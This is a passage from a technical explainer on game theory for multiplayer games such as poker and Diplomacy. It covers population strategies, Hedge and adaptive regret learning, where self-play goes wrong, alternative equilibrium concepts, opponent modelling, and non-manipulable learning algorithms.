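These two cases depend on whether the opponents can differ and on who has to commit to a strategy first. If Ann commits first, her strategy has to work without any knowledge of how the others play. If the opponents commit first, she can choose her reply to them. This gives four values, where U is Ann's average payoff, x is her strategy and the y's are her opponents' strategies:

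| Opponents | Who commits first | Ann's guaranteed average | Majority game | Reverse game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May differ | Ann | max over x, min over y₂, …, yₙ, of U(x, y₂, …, yₙ) | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| May differ | Opponents | min over y₂, …, yₙ, max over x, of U(x, y₂, …, yₙ) | 0 | −1/2 |
| All use the same strategy | Ann | max over x, min over y, of U(x, y, …, y) | −1/2 | 0 |
| All use the same strategy | Opponents | min over y, max over x, of U(x, y, …, y) | 0 | 0 |

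The first row is Ann's maximin value. Only the last row is zero in every symmetric zero-sum game. The proof has two parts.

If all of Ann's opponents use the same strategy y, she can get an average payoff of zero by using y too, because all players then have the same average payoff and the payoffs add up to zero. She can't always get more than that. Nash proved in 1951 that every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, and if her opponents all use that strategy, no reply earns her more than the zero she would get by using it too.

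Ge and colleagues therefore make the last value their target. Under this target, Ann should find out what the others are doing and play a best response to it, which need not be an equilibrium strategy.

### Why a large pool resembles one opponent

Opponents at a real table don't all use the same strategy. But suppose a site has N players, and define the **population strategy** as picking one of them at random and playing as that person would. If all of Ann's opponents used this strategy, that would be almost the same as seating her with randomly chosen players from the site. The only difference is that two opponents might imitate the same player, which can't happen with real players because nobody can take two seats.

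That rarely happens in a large pool. Ge and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, and prove that for any strategy Ann uses, her average payoffs in the two situations differ by at most

2(n − 2)² / N

With six players at the table and 10,000 in the pool, the bound is 2 × 16 / 10,000 = 0.0032. With two players, the bound is zero because there is only one opponent to pick.

Random seating helps Ann in the reverse game. Suppose half the pool always picks 0 and the other half always picks 1. Ann still loses 1/2 whenever she meets one of each, which happens half the time. But a quarter of the time, both opponents pick the number she didn't, and she wins 1. Her average is zero. The guarantee therefore covers only her average over many tables, and she can still lose at any one of them.

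Whether a bound of 0.0032 is small depends on the stakes. In six-player no-limit hold'em with 100 big blinds each, the most a player can win in a hand is 500 big blinds, so 1 on this scale means 500 big blinds and the bound is 1.6 big blinds a hand. A strong professional usually wins about 0.05 big blinds a hand, and the pool would need 320,000 players to bring the bound down to that level. The real difference is probably far smaller, because five random picks from 10,000 people include a repeat only about once in a thousand tables, and few hands involve everyone's full stack.

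The bound is uninformative for small pools. Pluribus faced 13 professionals, five at a time, which gives a bound of 2 × 16 / 13, or about 2.5, but two average payoffs between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2.

Large pools also make it reasonable to assume that opponents change slowly. One person at the table may adapt to Ann quickly, but the pool as a whole won't, because its thousands of members rarely meet her.

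### Learning a pool that stays the same

If the population strategy never changes, Ann can use a standard regret-minimizing method called **Hedge**. It starts with equal weights on all actions and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it computes what each action would have earned against the opponents' moves and multiplies that action's weight by e^(learning rate × payoff).

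Suppose Ann is playing the majority game with a learning rate of 1, and both opponents pick 1 in the first round. Picking 0 would have earned −1 and picking 1 would have earned 0, so the weight on 0 becomes 0.37 and the weight on 1 is 1. In the second round she picks 1 with probability 0.73. The learning rate falls as the rounds go on, so each round matters less.

With high probability, Ann's average payoff over T rounds is lower than the best single action's by at most a constant times √(log A / T), where A is the number of actions. Against identical opponents, the best action earns at least zero, which is an equal share, so Ann gets at least an equal share minus this error. The error grows slowly with the number of actions because it depends only on the logarithm of A.

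### Learning a pool that changes

The best single action is a poor standard when the pool changes. If everyone else picks 0 for the first half of the match and 1 for the second, both fixed choices average −1/2, so a player with no regret could lose half a point a round. Ge and colleagues therefore use **dynamic regret**, which compares Ann's total with what she would have earned by playing the best action for each round. Against identical opponents, the total she is compared with is never below zero.

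How well a player can do depends on how much the pool of opponents changes. Let V be the sum, over all rounds of the match, of the largest change in any action's expected payoff from one round to the next. Strongly Adaptive Online Learner runs many copies of Hedge, each over its own stretch of rounds, and gives more influence to the copies that have been doing well. Copies that started recently aren't affected by how the pool played long ago.

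The best stretch length L balances two losses. In short stretches Ann has too little data and loses about 1/√L a round. In long ones her information goes out of date and she loses about V × L / T a round. The two losses are equal when L is (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then (V/T)^(1/3).

If the pool changes faster, Ann may do better by copying the move Bob played in the previous round. His move was a random draw from that round's common strategy, so she would average zero against that round's opponents. Any average loss comes only from how much the pool has changed since then. Ge and colleagues call this behaviour cloning, though it involves no training.

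| The pool | Method | What Ann's average is compared with | Size of the error, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | Hedge | Best single action | 1/√T |
| Changes slowly | Adaptive Hedge | Best action in every round | (V/T)^(1/3) |
| Changes faster | Copying | Equal share | V/T |

Copying has a much smaller error than the adaptive method, but its error is measured from an equal share, which is a lower standard than the best possible play. If payoffs shift by an average of 0.001 a round, copying gets Ann within about 0.001 of an equal share, while the adaptive method gets her within about 0.1 of the best possible play. The adaptive method's guarantee is therefore better only if the best play would earn her more than about 0.1 a round above an equal share.

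Neither error rate can be improved much. For copying, Ge and colleagues divide the match into V blocks and toss a coin before each one to decide whether all the opponents pick 0 or all pick 1. Whatever method Ann uses, she has an even chance of picking the wrong number in the first round of each block. She loses 1 for each mistake, so she loses at least V/2 on average. The argument for the adaptive method is similar, but the opponents lean only slightly towards one number, so Ann can't tell which way they lean before they change.

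### Self-play on the losing side

Ge and colleagues compared how Hedge and simple versions of the training methods behind Pluribus, Suphx and the piKL Diplomacy program did against opponents that never changed. The three training methods were self-play from scratch, self-play starting from an imitation of the opponents, and self-play starting from that imitation with a penalty for moving away from it.

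In the majority game, both opponents picked 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51. Always picking 1 therefore earns about 0.01 a round and always picking 0 loses about 0.01. Each method trained 100 times:

| Method | Runs that settled on 0, the losing number |
|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% |
| Self-play from imitation | 48% |
| The same with a penalty of 0.00001 | 50% |
| The same with a penalty of 0.0001 | 46% |
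| The same with a penalty of 0.001 | 42% |
| The same with a penalty of 0.01 | 42% |
| Hedge | 0% |

The reported payoffs are −0.01 for self-play and +0.01 for Hedge, but the self-play figure covers only the runs that settled on 0. The other runs earned as much as Hedge, so self-play averaged about zero overall. Self-play still looks unhelpful here, since playing the imitation unchanged would have earned exactly zero without the risk of a loss.

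The other test was the Switch Dominance Game, a 30-player game built to mislead self-play. Everyone picks A, B or C. If more than six players pick A, then B beats A and C, and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats A and B, and B beats A. Each player wins 1 if anyone picked a weaker letter, and the players with weaker letters split the loss.

The 29 opponents picked A with probability 0.399, B with 0.6 and C with 0.001. Suppose 12 of them pick A and 17 pick B. If Ann picks B, she wins 1. If she picks C, she alone loses 1 to each of the 12 A players, plus her share of what the B players win, for a total loss of about 13.3. On average, picking C lost 12.67 a round and picking B won 1.00. Hedge always learned to pick B, and every version of self-play learned to pick C.

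Self-play went wrong because the imagined opponents changed along with the learner. At first many copies pick A, so B does best and the copies shift towards B. Soon too few pick A for the rule that favours B to apply, and C becomes the best letter. If every copy picks C, none gains by switching, so self-play has found an equilibrium. But the real opponents still pick A 40% of the time.

### How far these results reach

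Both games are tiny, and Ge and colleagues chose the opponents' strategies to be difficult for the tested methods. With opponents at 49/51, the side self-play ends up on depends on chance. If the opponents had picked 1 much more often, self-play that started from imitation would probably have settled on 1 nearly every time. The tested methods also did not use search, which contributed much of the strength of Pluribus and the Diplomacy programs.

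The result in the Switch Dominance Game depends on opponents who never learn. Players who pick A lose about 1.6 a round, so real people would probably stop picking it. Once fewer than seven of the 30 picked A, C would be the best choice and self-play would be right. Self-play can be seen as a prediction of where a pool of learners will end up, and Hedge as a response to how the pool plays now. Which works better depends on how fast the pool learns.

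Hedge could also draw as many samples as it needed from the opponents' true strategy, which real programs can't do. Without that ability, Ann would have to see about 6,800 of her opponents' moves in the majority game to be 95% sure which number they favour. In a complex game, a program learns how the population plays by imitation, which introduces errors. The nearest thing to a practical test is BRBot, a Diplomacy program trained as a best response to an imitation of human players. It did well against people, but it did much worse than Diplodocus in the larger test against other programs.

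Hidden information causes another problem. The theory treats a whole plan for playing poker as one action and assumes that Ann sees each opponent's action. After a real hand, she has seen only what her opponents did with the cards they held, and often not the cards themselves.

Ge and colleagues found that opponents who set out to beat any of the learned strategies, including those learned with Hedge, could do so easily. A player who kept running Hedge would eventually adapt, but a program that stopped learning would keep losing.

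### Other goals for multiplayer games

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) suggests that players aim for a **correlated equilibrium** instead of a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their part, and no player can gain by disobeying alone.

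One example is two drivers meeting at a crossroads. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each goes one time in eleven, so both wait 83% of the time and they crash once in 121 meetings. A traffic light that randomly lets one of them through creates a correlated equilibrium in which they never both wait or crash. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

But a single player can't work out what to do from this alone. The drivers still have to agree on which correlated equilibrium the light should use, and rivals at a poker table have no shared signal like it. Marris and colleagues propose a rule that always selects the correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are spread most evenly, which helps if everyone adopts it. They state that neither kind of equilibrium can be used directly to instruct a player in games with many players.

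Another proposal is the **evolutionarily stable strategy**. If nearly everyone in a population uses it, a small group that plays differently does worse. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding such strategies in symmetric games with several players. The idea suits large populations, but some games have no such strategy, and others have more than one. In the majority game, always picking 0 and always picking 1 are both stable, while tossing a coin is not. Ann can therefore use stability to rule out tossing a coin, but not to choose between the other two equilibria.

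A player could also try never to earn less than any rival. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) proves that this is always possible in a symmetric two-player game, because the difference between the two payoffs defines a zero-sum game and von Neumann's theorem applies. The paper extends the idea only to certain games with more players. No player can guarantee it in the majority game, because two opponents who vote together can hold Ann to −1/2 while they average 1/4 each.

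### Modelling each opponent

Ge and colleagues' methods learn one strategy for the whole pool. A player who meets the same opponents repeatedly can learn about each of them separately, as Ganzfried and colleagues' program did in three-player Kuhn poker. It won more than any of the equilibrium programs, but only when it started from a sensible guess about the opponents.

The number of strategy combinations the program has to weigh after every hand grows quickly with the number of opponents. With ten sampled strategies for each opponent, there are 100 combinations for two opponents and 100,000 for five. Using fewer samples would save time, but results in Kuhn poker improved steadily as the number of samples rose. The program also assumes that its opponents' strategies don't change.

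Hidden cards make modelling harder still, as *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Ann can count how often Bob plays each move. In poker, if Bob folds to a bet, she doesn't know whether he had the 1, 2 or 3, so she doesn't know which of her estimates of his play to update.

Recent work on adapting to weak players has mostly studied two-player games. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network that takes as input the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. They trained it against strong and weak past versions of itself and against hand-coded players with typical faults. In two-player Leduc hold'em, it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from the weak players, compared with 0.5 for a version trained only against strong copies. Hiding the record of earlier hands from the trained network roughly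 halved its winnings.

It learned to do this without playing noticeably worse against equilibrium strategies. With two players, an adaptive program can always fall back on equilibrium play, which can't lose on average. A program facing two opponents has no such fallback if it misreads them. Even a perfect model of the opponents would not always be enough. In the reverse majority game, Ann knows exactly what Bob and Cat will do and still loses.

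### Opponents who steer the learners

A player who learns from her opponents also gives them a way to influence her. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) studies this with several learners and one opponent who plans ahead. In its example, sellers in an online marketplace use algorithms to set prices, and the marketplace's owner can watch those algorithms and design rules to take more of the profit.

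The sellers' algorithms are **jointly non-manipulable** if the owner can do no better in the long run by changing strategy over time than by committing to one fixed strategy, which may be mixed. Researchers already knew how to achieve this with a single seller, whose algorithm needs low **swap regret**, meaning that she couldn't have gained much by replacing one action with another every time she used it.

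Collina and colleagues prove that with two or more sellers, low swap regret for each seller isn't enough. The sellers randomize independently in any one round, but their play can become correlated over time, for example if both charge high prices on even days and low prices on odd days. The owner may be able to profit from creating such patterns.

They then construct algorithms that do protect the sellers, as long as all the sellers use matching versions and know one another's payoffs. The algorithms steer long-run play towards outcomes in which the sellers are in equilibrium with each other, given some fixed strategy of the owner's. To do this, they must compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game in every round. This heavy computation is unavoidable, because any fast algorithm that achieved both low regret and joint non-manipulability could also quickly find equilibria in games with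 one player fewer, which is a PPAD-complete problem.
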